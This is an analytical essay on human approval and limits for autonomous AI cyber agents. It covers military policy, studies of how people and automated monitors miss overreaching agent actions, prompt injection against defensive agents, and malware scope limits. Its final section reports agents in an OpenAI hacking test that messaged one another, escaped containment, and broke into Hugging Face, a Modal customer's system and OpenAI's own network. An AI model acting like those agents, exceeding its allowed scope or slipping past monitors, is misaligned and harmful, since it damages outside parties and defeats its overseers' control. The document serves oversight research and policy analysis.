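Nayak and colleagues want a legislature, and not just the executive, to authorise the deployment of any autonomous cyber weapon whose permitted targets include civilian ones. This would involve people outside the chain of command. But a legislature could not approve each operation, and the agent in the clinic case had no civilian target in its package.

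Gagnard proposes a treaty under which states would verify one another's "human-on-the-loop" safeguards, which would not require approval before each action. Verification would be difficult because a state could show inspectors a version of an agent that waits for a supervisor and then use one that doesn't.

The United States and China may have accepted a still looser principle. In November 2026, Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks did not mention it. Even if both governments stand by the agreement, a general who sets an objective and sees nothing more until the operation is over could count as "involved".

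Researchers also recognise a middle course, in which an agent asks for approval only at a few points. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and sorted agents into four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent only gives recommendations. At the second it assists an operator, and at the third it carries out parts of the work but needs approval at "critical decision points". At the highest level it does everything with little or no human intervention. The survey found that offensive agents tend to have more autonomy than defensive ones, which often need human approval. The risk to outsiders would suggest giving offensive agents less autonomy, since defensive agents mostly change their owners' computers.

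### What Army Cyber Command has promised

Lieutenant General Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, has described several times what agents may decide there. In April 2026 Eubank told reporters that AI was "not just about augmenting the human", and that if it were, "we're going to be more behind than we believe", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). After an Army wargame, Eubank said the command's biggest lesson was that it had to "determine risk acceptance" for agents, Breaking Defense reported.

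At a conference in August, General Eubank said the command's leaders met daily to decide which risks a human should answer for and which an agent could. DefenseScoop quoted him as saying that, for now, "humans are all responsible for risk" and "we have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". A reader's comment under SIGNAL Media's coverage of the conference quotes him as saying that humans were "in and on the loop" every day.

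In October, Eubank described human oversight of AI agents in terms of work rather than risk. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) quotes him as saying, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop." Staff watched agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decided whether an agent could do a given task unsupervised. Each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. Lawrence reported that, at the same conference, Eubank described writing guardrails from human experience and then asking how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

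The August and October statements make different commitments. A commander can be responsible for a risk without having seen the action that created it, so the August statement would allow agents to act alone as long as a human was held responsible. The arrangements Ceder describes are looser than the wording of the October statement, which sounds stricter than the August one. Staff who watch an agent are on the loop, and a daily check-in is much weaker than approval before each action.

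Both statements also applied only to "right now". The general has been open about wanting to relax the limits. Ceder reports that the main attraction is speed, with Eubank saying that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. The command's plans for ECHOTRIBBLE don't contradict the promise, because no finished tool is known to exist, but the promise would have to change before anyone could use the tool as planned.

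### How well people judge an agent's requests

Human approval protects outsiders only if people refuse bad requests. People tend to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. They also get used to prompts and stop reading them. Several recent studies have measured how people respond when agents ask for permission, mostly in office work or programming.

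Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while an automated check that uses an AI model to review each action blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

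The testers caught only six commands that the automated check had missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Anthropic sells the product that includes this check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk, and they might have been more careful with a real network. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to catch than most mistakes in a hacking operation.

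Better information helps people judge an agent's requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. In the study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using four designs of approval prompt.

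| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence may be due to chance, since each design had only 20 reviewers. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests whether the design stated the consequence or showed the log. An intrusion that moves through five machines is this kind of chain.

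People are also lenient towards actions that seem helpful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action separately let through 40 percent of those seven, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Of these participants, 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. A reviewer who wants a hacking operation to succeed may likewise see an unrequested detour through a hosting company as helpful and allow it.

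Another group in Yan's study set standing rules for whole categories of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions referred to them. The study does not establish why they approved more than the first group, and recruitment for this group was not fully random. But participants in every group reported feeling in control, so a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that supervision is working.

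Field data fit the experiments. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before a task. Most prompts concern safe commands, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another method, so these figures don't show how often users make the wrong decision. They suggest that people think harder about a single plan than about a long series of commands, which is a reason to have humans review the target and the route rather than every command.

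Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. That could be good on-the-loop supervision, but we can't tell from the number of interruptions whether they came at the right moments. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watched agents depended on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were.

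None of these studies tested military operators. An officer with legal training who could face a court martial may be more careful than a paid tester, but may also be more tired, have a commander waiting, and know less about the foreign network than a programmer knows about a code project. Until someone tests military cyber operators, there is little reason to assume that they would catch most bad requests.

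### Fifty agents and one reviewer

Suppose a command runs 50 agents, each taking 120 actions an hour. If every action needs approval, the agents make 6,000 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, those requests take 50 hours to review, so the command needs 50 reviewers working without breaks. If reviewers saw the short description from Hossain and colleagues' study, which took people 16 seconds to judge, the command would need only 27 of them, but they might approve more than half of the unsafe requests.

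If the agents refer only 2 percent of their actions, the total falls to 120 requests an hour, which one person can handle. That person would still reach the fiftieth request after 25 minutes, about when Anthropic's testers were missing almost everything. A reviewer who sees only risky requests may stay more alert than the testers, who mostly saw routine ones, but the command would still be unwise to have one person review requests for a whole shift.

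The safety of this arrangement depends on who picks the 2 percent. If the agent picks, the same error that leads it to take a wrong action may also keep it from asking for approval. For example, an agent that wrongly treats the hosting company's software as part of the job will have no reason to ask for permission.

A separate AI system could instead pick which decisions go to a human. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version of its automated check. A fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. A slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions. With both stages, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of the overreaching ones.

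The command would face the same choice. At 6,000 actions an hour, the filter alone would send people about 510 ordinary requests, enough to keep more than four reviewers busy. Adding the second stage would cut that to 24 requests, or 12 minutes of work, but more than twice as many bad actions would get past the check. A commander's decision about how many reviewers to employ therefore also determines how many bad actions go unreviewed.

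When the check missed an overreaching action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asked for a tidy-up had not agreed to the destructive command the agent chose. In the clinic case, an AI reviewer could similarly have treated "disable the server within a week" as consent to any method of doing so.

Referring flagged actions to a person can also let through more bad actions than blocking them outright. Suppose the check misses 17 percent of bad actions and a person approves 24 percent of those it refers. About 37 percent of bad actions then go ahead (17 percent, plus 24 percent of the remaining 83), compared with 17 percent if the check blocked everything it flagged. These rates come from different studies, so the combined figure is only an illustration. A person is still needed to allow justified exceptions, but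 the agent should treat no answer as a refusal.

Fixed rules are more predictable than either kind of AI judgment. Anthropic's check has rules against destroying data, disabling logs, searching for passwords and changing shared systems. A hacking agent may have to do all of these things to its target, so a military version would need rules based on who owns the machine. The simplest rule would refer any attempt to enter a machine not listed in the package to a person. This rule would fail if the list were wrong, and in an air-gapped network, where the agent could not contact anyone, it could only block the attempt. But a person would have written the rule before the operation, and the approving official could read it with the rest of the package.

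### What approval could have done for the clinic

In the clinic case, such a rule would have triggered an approval request at the hosting company's software, probably the only request a person could have judged usefully. The later settings change would have looked routine, and nobody could have foreseen its effect without knowing what else ran on the machine.

If the prompt had given only the tool, the address and the flaw, a supervisor with another 119 requests to answer in that hour would probably have approved the request, especially as the agent was one step from an approved target. A better prompt would have shown that the machine belonged to a company in a third country, was shared by other customers, and was not mentioned in the package.

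Even then, the supervisor could not have discovered the clinic in 30 seconds. The supervisor would have had to ask analysts who else used the machine, and they might have needed a day to find out. There was time for this, because the package allowed a week. The supervisor also lacked the authority to approve the route alone, because the package did not mention other people's machines and only the official who signed it could add one.

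The right response was therefore to refuse for the time being and escalate the request with the analysts' findings. The official might have chosen another route, or accepted the risk and told operators to do the work by hand after the clinic closed.

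## Automated responses approved in advance

Defenders whose network is under attack may have only minutes to respond, whereas the official in the clinic case had a week to consider another route. They therefore want to decide on their response before an attack begins. Under an advance authorisation, an official approves a class of actions before the event that triggers them, and software then carries them out without further approval.

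Suppose an officer signs an order on Monday that lets software block any address sending a certain kind of attack traffic to an army base. On Thursday night, while the officer is asleep, the software blocks 400 addresses. Nobody approved the blocks individually, but the officer decided that the software should block such addresses, could have refused, and can answer for the result. If the software also wiped a foreign server that night, nobody would have decided that it should. The order should therefore be worded so that someone reading it on Monday could tell which of Thursday's actions it would cover.

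### Where legal authority changes

The 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the American armed forces' doctrine for cyber operations, sorts defensive actions by whose network they affect. A standing order already authorises "internal defensive measures" on the Defense Department's own network. Actions outside the defended network without the permission of the affected system's owner are "response actions", which need a separate military order and careful thought about scope and rules of engagement. A 2022 edition has replaced this one, so some details may have changed.

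The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret 2012 directive that the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked, also had a separate category for responses that affect outside systems without breaking into any computer. In 2018, President Trump replaced the directive with a memorandum on approving operations, whose text is secret.

Suppose the hacking group from the clinic case has hijacked a machine at a hosting company. The group controls that machine from its rented server and uses it to attack the base. The base's defenders could respond in several ways.

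| Response | Authority needed |
|---|---|
| Block the traffic or disconnect an infected computer on the base | The standing order |
| Clean the hijacked machine with the hosting company's permission | An order to defend a network outside the department |
| Break the hijacked machine's connection from outside, without entering it | A separate order for a response action |
| Enter the hijacked machine without permission and stop the traffic | A separate order for a response action |
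| Disable the group's rented server | A separate order for a response action; physical damage could make it a use of force |

Authority to act depends more on who owns the affected systems and what permission exists than on how much harm the action could do. The standing order may cover disconnecting computers in a military hospital but not interrupting one stream of traffic at a hosting company, even though disconnecting the hospital computers could hurt more people.

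### What is public about the standing rules of engagement

Standing rules of engagement apply to every unit until someone changes them, so they are well suited to authorising responses in advance. The American rules for cyber operations are secret, but parts of their history are known. A directive that President George W. Bush signed in 2004 sent all decisions about cyber operations through the National Security Council, the President's main forum for security policy. By about 2013, officials were close to finishing rules that would let commanders answer a direct cyberattack with their own cyber operation without asking the White House. Under those rules, senior officers would still have had to give the order.

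The 2012 directive is more specific. It let the Secretary of Defense, or the head of another agency with suitable powers, take an "Emergency Cyber Action" when there was no time to obtain the President's approval. That official had to determine that:

- the action was necessary in self-defence to prevent imminent deaths or damage of lasting national importance;
- defending the network or calling in law enforcement would not be enough;
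- the action was unlikely to cause "significant consequences", which included deaths, retaliation against the United States and serious economic harm;
- its purpose and its results would be non-lethal;
- its size and duration would be no greater than necessary.

The official also had to coordinate with other agencies where practicable and report to the President as soon as feasible. These conditions would be a good starting point for an automatic system. But they were written for a senior official to apply during the emergency, and software can't easily judge whether a response will provoke retaliation.

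Another part of the directive came closer to automation. It told agencies to write criteria for responding to persistent hostile activity and have the President approve those criteria in advance. Agencies would then have to use the least action that worked. They also had to make reasonable efforts to identify the targets' owners and locations, and anyone else who might suffer. For most operations outside the country, they needed the consent of any state where they expected effects, although in self-defence they could notify that state afterwards.

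None of this shows whether current American rules allow software to act on its own outside military networks. Dotterrer and colleagues observe that rules of engagement assume a human is acting and will need revision as AI agents do more of the work.

### MonsterMind

The idea of an automatic counterattack is older than AI agents. In August 2014, Wired published interviews in which Snowden described MonsterMind, a programme at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. According to the passage quoted in Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'*, the software would watch internet traffic for patterns that indicated a foreign attack and block the attack from entering the country. Similar programs had done this for decades, but MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

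Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries and can disguise its source, SecurityWeek reported at the time. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States would then retaliate against a Russian target.

The evidence for the programme is thin. According to *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, Wired's own analysis, it was unclear whether MonsterMind existed, and Snowden had said only that it was in the works when he left. It is not known what "fire back" meant, and it could have covered anything from breaking a connection to destroying a computer.

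Wired compared it with Plan X, a five-year, $110 million programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One aim of Plan X was to let the military launch very fast attacks from prewritten scenarios. An official can read such a scenario before approving it, but reviewing a response in advance would be much harder with an agent that works it out during the attack.

### The Army's wargame and the risk continuum

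On 27 April 2026 the U.S. Army brought 14 executives from technology and security companies to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise, according to its *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The companies included Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. In the scenario, a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific has turned into a cyber war. An adversary uses AI to attack Army networks in repeated waves, adapting each time to the Army's defences.

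Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes an exercise that was more a seminar than a simulation, in which each executive suggested how to handle the crisis and officers asked questions. Afterwards Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked whether human involvement should "vary based on the situation we're in", since the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Eubank told the staff of Army Cyber Command to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", which would give agents more freedom to act as the threat became more serious. In peacetime, for instance, an agent might warn a person about an intrusion, while in a war it might itself cut off part of the network.

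Officials told Axios that the purpose of the exercise was to learn how AI could secure the Army's own networks, not how to use it in attacks. Pugh said that agents should be able to take "a response action". The doctrine uses that term for action outside the defended network, but Pugh probably didn't mean it that way, because he was discussing how to stop a breach.

The Army is already buying tools for this kind of defence, though it has not published a continuum. Lawrence reported that by October the Army had narrowed more than 100 submissions to two companies for Project Griffin, a planned set of agents to defend its networks.

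The Army should base a continuum of automated responses on both the threat and the harm a wrong response would do. War makes delay more harmful, but it can also make a mistaken response more harmful, and it gives an enemy more reason to provoke one. Software could start blocking traffic by itself at a fairly low threat level, while a person might still have to approve disabling a foreign machine even in wartime. A named commander should decide when to move along the continuum, because if software decided, an attacker could loosen the Army's rules by making the threat appear greater.

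### Whether human approval is too slow

Eubank argues for automation on the grounds that AI tools can find and exploit flaws faster than people can fix them, so telling defenders to "patch faster" is "just unrealistic". Dotterrer and colleagues likewise argue that defenders now face attacks that move as fast as a language model produces text.

Public accounts of the wargame give no measured attack or response times. The scenario assumed the attacker was faster than human defenders, so the exercise could not test whether this is true. Most of the named participants sell AI or security products, though they may still be right about the attacker's speed.

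With the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, people took about 33 seconds to judge a request. In that time, an attacking agent that takes 120 actions an hour would complete about one action, but 100 such agents would complete about 110. A response that had not been approved in advance would take much longer to approve, because a lawyer and a senior official would have to consider it. If they needed four hours, one agent could take another 480 actions.

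The need for speed is a strong reason to pre-approve automated actions on the defenders' own network, where the standing order already gives them authority. It is a weaker reason to pre-approve attacks on outside machines, because once the base has blocked the hostile traffic, defenders can often wait to act against the hijacked machine until analysts have found out who owns it. Waiting is harder to justify when a flood of traffic could fill the base's internet connection before it reaches the filter, or when a single server is attacking hundreds of organisations that cannot all defend themselves.

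### What 99 percent accuracy would mean

If an automatic system disables 1,000 machines and has correctly identified the attacker's machine in 99 percent of cases, it has disabled 10 wrong ones. If it had only blocked traffic, someone could unblock the 10 addresses the next morning, but disabling the machines could leave several clinics without patient records.

A thousand responses is a plausible number. Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The command's director, General Josh Rudd, did not break the figure down, so it is unknown how many involved foreign computers.

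Human approval would prevent some of the mistakes, but it would also block some correct responses. If reviewers approved 24 percent of the wrong responses and 86 percent of the right ones, as people did with that same prompt, they would let through two or three of the 10 wrong ones and refuse about 139 of the 990 right ones. Reviewing all 1,000 would take one person about nine hours. Judging the source of an attack is a different task from the one Hossain and colleagues tested, so the real rates could be much better or worse.

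A system described as 99 percent accurate can still hit the wrong party in most of its responses when attacks are rare. Suppose it examines a million connections, of which 1,000 are attacks, and it detects 99 percent of the attacks but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless connections. It would flag 990 attacks and 9,990 harmless connections. If it responded to every flagged connection, about 91 percent of its responses would hit the wrong party. An official who is told that a system is 99 percent accurate should ask whether that is the share of connections it classifies correctly or the share of its responses that hit an attacker.

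### Innocent machines and false signals

Denning and Strawser, in *Active Cyber Defense*, note that people regard "hack back", or striking at the source of an attack, as dangerous, partly because the apparent source may be an innocent party's computer. But to interrupt hostile traffic, a defender needs to know only which machine is sending it, not who the attacker is, even if the machine's owner is innocent. According to *JP 3-12*, defensive countermeasures outside the network are normally non-destructive, typically affect only the hostile activity and not the systems behind it, and end when the threat stops.

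This reply works for a hijacked machine that is sending the traffic, but not if the attacker has forged the source address, because the response then hits a machine that sent nothing. Forgery is easy in a flood of one-way traffic but much harder in a connection where both sides exchange messages. An authorisation could therefore permit nothing beyond blocking when the traffic is one-way. The reply also doesn't fully cover the hosting company's other customers, who may share the hijacked machine and lose service if a response goes wrong.

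With AI agents, an attacker may be able to manipulate the agent as well as the traffic. Language models don't reliably separate instructions from the text they are analysing, so an attacker can hide instructions in a file or log that the agent will read. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers defeated 12 published defences against attacks on language models, with success rates above 90 percent. A hostile state might use such a method to choose which machine an American agent attacks. The errors would then no longer be random, so 99 percent accuracy in tests would be a poor guide to how often the agent errs when someone is manipulating it.

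### Two automatic systems

Suppose two rival states each have a system that disables any foreign machine attacking their network. The first state's system disables a server in the second. The second state's system treats this as an attack and disables the machine it came from, which triggers another response. This could repeat many times before an official in either state reads the first alert.

Just Security observes that decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators could pause, redirect or abort an operation. Its main concern is an operation that spreads too far, or that a nuclear-armed state mistakes for an attack on its nuclear command systems. Faster operations would leave less time to explain the mistake.

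Defenders could limit this risk by allowing one response to each trigger and forbidding the system to respond to retaliation. But the system might not recognise retaliation, which may come from a different address and look like a new attack. A limit on the total number of responses is more reliable because it doesn't require the system to tell the two apart. After 20 responses, for example, the system would go back to blocking traffic until a person had reviewed the incident.

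### The law of countermeasures

In American doctrine, a countermeasure can be any technique that makes enemy activity less effective. International law uses the word more narrowly, for an otherwise unlawful act that a state may commit to make another state stop its own unlawful act. The usual reference is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001.

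Under the articles, a countermeasure must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury and must end once the other state complies. It must also be directed at the state responsible for the original wrong, so defenders must link the attacking machine to its operators, and the operators to a state. If the hackers are ordinary criminals for whom no state is responsible, the law of countermeasures normally does not justify disabling their server. According to the commission's commentary, a state acts at its own risk if it gets the facts wrong, so a 99 percent success rate would not excuse the 10 mistakes.

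The duty to give notice is more disputed. The articles require the injured state to announce its countermeasures, offer to negotiate and call on the other state to stop. If it must act urgently to protect its rights, it can skip the announcement and the offer. Britain has argued since 2018 that a state responding to a cyber intrusion does not always have to give prior notice, because notice could expose secret capabilities. A government that uses automatic responses would probably rely on urgency, but urgency is hard to claim if blocking the traffic has already stopped the attack. The government could also publish a general warning in advance, but this would only partly meet the requirement because it could not name the wrongful act or the state behind it.

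Not every automatic response needs this justification. Blocking traffic on one's own network is normally lawful, and states disagree about whether merely entering a foreign server breaks international law. A state facing an armed attack can rely on self-defence, which was the basis for the emergency actions in the 2012 directive. A state facing grave and imminent danger can sometimes plead necessity, even if it doesn't know who is responsible. But both situations are exceptional, and officials would have to build the tests for them into the trigger.

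### What the authorisation would have to specify

An advance authorisation for responses outside the defended network would need at least six terms. The wording below is invented.

| Term | Too vague | Specific enough to review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious attack | A listed type of attack traffic, detected by two separate sensors |
| Confidence | A probable source | A two-way connection to the machine, and recent intelligence that links it to the group; otherwise only block |
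| Permitted effect | Neutralise the threat | Interrupt the traffic for up to an hour; delete and change nothing else |
| Place | Adversary networks | Listed machines whose owners and other users analysts have checked this week |
| Expiry | Until further notice | After 72 hours or 20 responses, whichever comes first |
| Stop authority | The command | The duty officer, by name; the system also stops if it loses contact with that officer |

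If each response has a 99 percent chance of hitting the right machine and errors are independent, 20 responses have an 18 percent chance of hitting at least one wrong machine. The official who approves the responses should see that figure and decide whether the risk of interrupting a stranger's machine for an hour is acceptable.

These terms are easiest to apply to software that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Most current research agents for network defence work this way, according to Dotterrer and colleagues. The agents learn by trial and error in simulated networks and can take only the actions their designers gave them. An official can read the list, and testers can try each action on it. But these agents cope badly with unfamiliar networks, and designers must modify them to add a new response.

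An agent built on a language model can write a response that nobody has seen before. An authorisation could still cover it, but only by limiting what the agent may affect and where. Separate software would have to enforce those limits. The limits could be fairly wide on the defenders' own network, because the defenders know what their machines do, can restore them from backups and would suffer most of the harm from a mistake.

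Limits on effects are much harder to write outside that network. The same command might interrupt the hacking group's traffic on one machine and take a clinic's records offline on another, and the agent may not know which kind of machine it has reached. An official who authorises the agent to "neutralise" an attacker has approved a goal but not a class of actions. For foreign machines, the agent should choose only from responses that people have already tested and approved. If it devises a new one, it should keep blocking the traffic and send the proposal to a person.

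## Limits on scope, and operations that exceeded them

An official's approval, whether for one operation or a whole class of automatic responses, means little unless the software stays within the approved scope. Scope has four parts. The targets are the machines, accounts or people that the operation may affect. The methods are the ways it may reach them, including the routes it may take and the flaws it may exploit. The effects are what it may do to the targets, such as copying files or shutting down a service. The period is how long it has to do so.

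An operation can keep to most of its scope and still do harm. In the clinic case, the agent disabled the right server within the week, but it also changed a machine belonging to the hosting company. The package listed only one machine, so on a strict reading the agent exceeded its scope. On a loose reading it did not, because the hosting company's machine was only a route to the server and the package set no limit on routes. A package should state which reading applies, since the people involved may be liable for anything outside the scope.

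### Where a limit can sit

Programmers can code a limit into the tool itself, or the tool's environment can enforce it, for example through network rules or credentials that work only on certain systems. With an AI agent, operators can also state the limit in its instructions.

| Part of scope | Coded into the tool | Enforced by the surroundings | Stated in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | The program runs only on a machine with certain features | A gateway drops traffic to unlisted addresses | "Attack only this server" |
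| Methods | The program contains one approved way in | The agent has no credentials for other systems | "Do not use other people's machines" |
| Effects | The program can stop a service but has no command to delete files | The agent's account can read files but not change them | "Disable the server but delete nothing" |
| Period | The program stops working after a set date | The agent's access expires | "Finish within a week" |

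A limit written into a tool's code works even without a connection, but its author has to foresee when it will matter. A limit set by the tool's environment holds however the tool behaves, unless the tool can break it. An instruction to an AI agent only makes the requested behaviour more likely, because the agent's next step still depends on its model's output. Older hacking tools could not read instructions, so their authors had to write any limit into the code or do without one.

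### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best documented example of limits written into code. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* explains that the computers that program industrial controllers usually have no internet connection. The attackers could not count on controlling Stuxnet remotely once it was inside, so they had to build everything it needed, including its limits, into the program.

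Stuxnet checked the equipment before it sabotaged anything. It looked for one model of Siemens controller, connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of a motor) from two makers, one Finnish and one Iranian. It then monitored the motors and began the sabotage only after they had run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz for about 13 days. Stuxnet could have infected a water company that used the same controller for a few pumps, but the pumps would have kept working normally.

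Stuxnet also had limits on how it spread. It deleted itself from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers. It stopped copying itself from a computer to new sticks 21 days after infecting that computer. After 24 June 2012 it would not infect new machines.

Stuxnet still spread widely. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, with about 60 percent of them in Iran. The count included only machines that could contact the attackers' servers, so the real number was probably higher. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a history of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used samples to trace 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers had infected these five deliberately, and Stuxnet then spread to organisations that worked with them.

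The limit on USB sticks could not have prevented this, because it applied to each stick and not to the total. If every infected computer infects one stick, and every stick infects three more computers, the first computer leads to three infections, then nine, then 27, and the tenth round alone adds 59,049. Stuxnet could also spread across office networks without a stick. The expiry date could not have prevented this either, since it came three years after the earliest infection that Symantec could date and two years after a security company first reported the program.

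Stuxnet spread beyond the organisations it was aimed at, despite limits meant to contain it. Its limit on sabotage held, as far as anyone has shown, but it had a gap. An unfinished second routine, written for a different Siemens controller, did not look for particular equipment in the same way. Symantec found that this routine could accidentally change three values on such a controller if a data block with a certain number was already there, which might have disrupted a plant that nobody meant to attack.

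No authorisation for Stuxnet is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exceeded its authorised scope and can judge only the limits in its code. Symantec called the infections beyond the target "collateral damage" and thought the attackers might have considered them necessary for reaching a computer with no network connection. If the officials who approved the operation had also accepted them as necessary, the spread was within scope.

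### Gauss

Gauss, a surveillance program from 2012, had a stricter limit on its targets. It carried an encrypted payload (the part of a malicious program that does its main work) without the key needed to decrypt it. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains how the program tried to build the key from folder names on each computer. If the right names were missing, the payload stayed unreadable.

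Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of names without success, but it learned that one folder name had to begin with a special symbol or a letter from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew. It concluded that the attackers had designed the payload to "surgically target" systems with one specific program installed.

Gauss had a stronger limit than Stuxnet. Stuxnet carried runnable sabotage code and relied on a check to hold it back, so a programming error could have let the code run on the wrong machine. Cryptography Engineering's *On Gauss* (2012) explains that only a valid entry from the targeted computer would unlock Gauss's hidden sections. Without that entry, a machine had no payload it could run. The key depended on the computer's configuration, though, so a second computer with the same folder names would also have unlocked the payload.

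The lock also covered only the payload. The rest of the module still travelled on USB sticks, collected details about each computer it reached and saved them on the stick. So although the limit held, the module still took information from people who were not the payload's target. Encrypting a payload so that it cannot run on the wrong machine also prevents outside inspectors from reading it, so nobody outside the operation knows what this one would have done. Kaspersky noted that it was large enough to hold an attack on industrial equipment like Stuxnet's.

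### NotPetya

NotPetya had very weak limits. It struck Ukraine and other countries on 27 June 2017, and the American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. It looked like ransomware and demanded $300 in bitcoin to restore a victim's files. But according to ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots’ cunning backdoor* (2017), its developers intended to cause damage and did everything they could to make recovery very unlikely.

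The attackers hid their code in updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. ESET found that the code sent back the official identification number of each company using the program. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers therefore knew exactly which Ukrainian organisations they had reached and could have selected their victims individually.

Once NotPetya was inside a company, it could spread without the attackers choosing targets. *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis NotPetya* (Gofman, 2017) describes several techniques it used to move across internal networks. It had no known check on which company or country the next computer belonged to, and many companies' networks cross borders. CyberScoop's *Early indications point to Sandworm hacking group for global ransomware attack* reported that it probably left Ukraine through private connections between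 foreign businesses and Ukrainian organisations. The Danish shipping company Maersk was among the victims. A White House assessment later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Apart from the choice of entry point, NotPetya had no limit on its targets. It may still have stayed within its authorisation. CyberScoop cited evidence that its developers had built it to disrupt Ukrainian organisations "and their affiliates", and a foreign company with an office in Kyiv could count as an affiliate. The officials behind it may also not have cared where it spread.

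Stuxnet reached at least as many countries as NotPetya but did far less damage outside its target, because its stray copies mostly did nothing, while NotPetya's destroyed data. An official reviewing a tool that spreads should therefore ask what a copy will do on a machine outside the target, as well as how many such machines it might reach.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a piece of software with a specified flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that any other approach would fail. It also tried to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

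Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

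OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, between 10 and 13 July they used login credentials left exposed on the internet, broke into the company's systems, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a system belonging to a customer of another company, Modal. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

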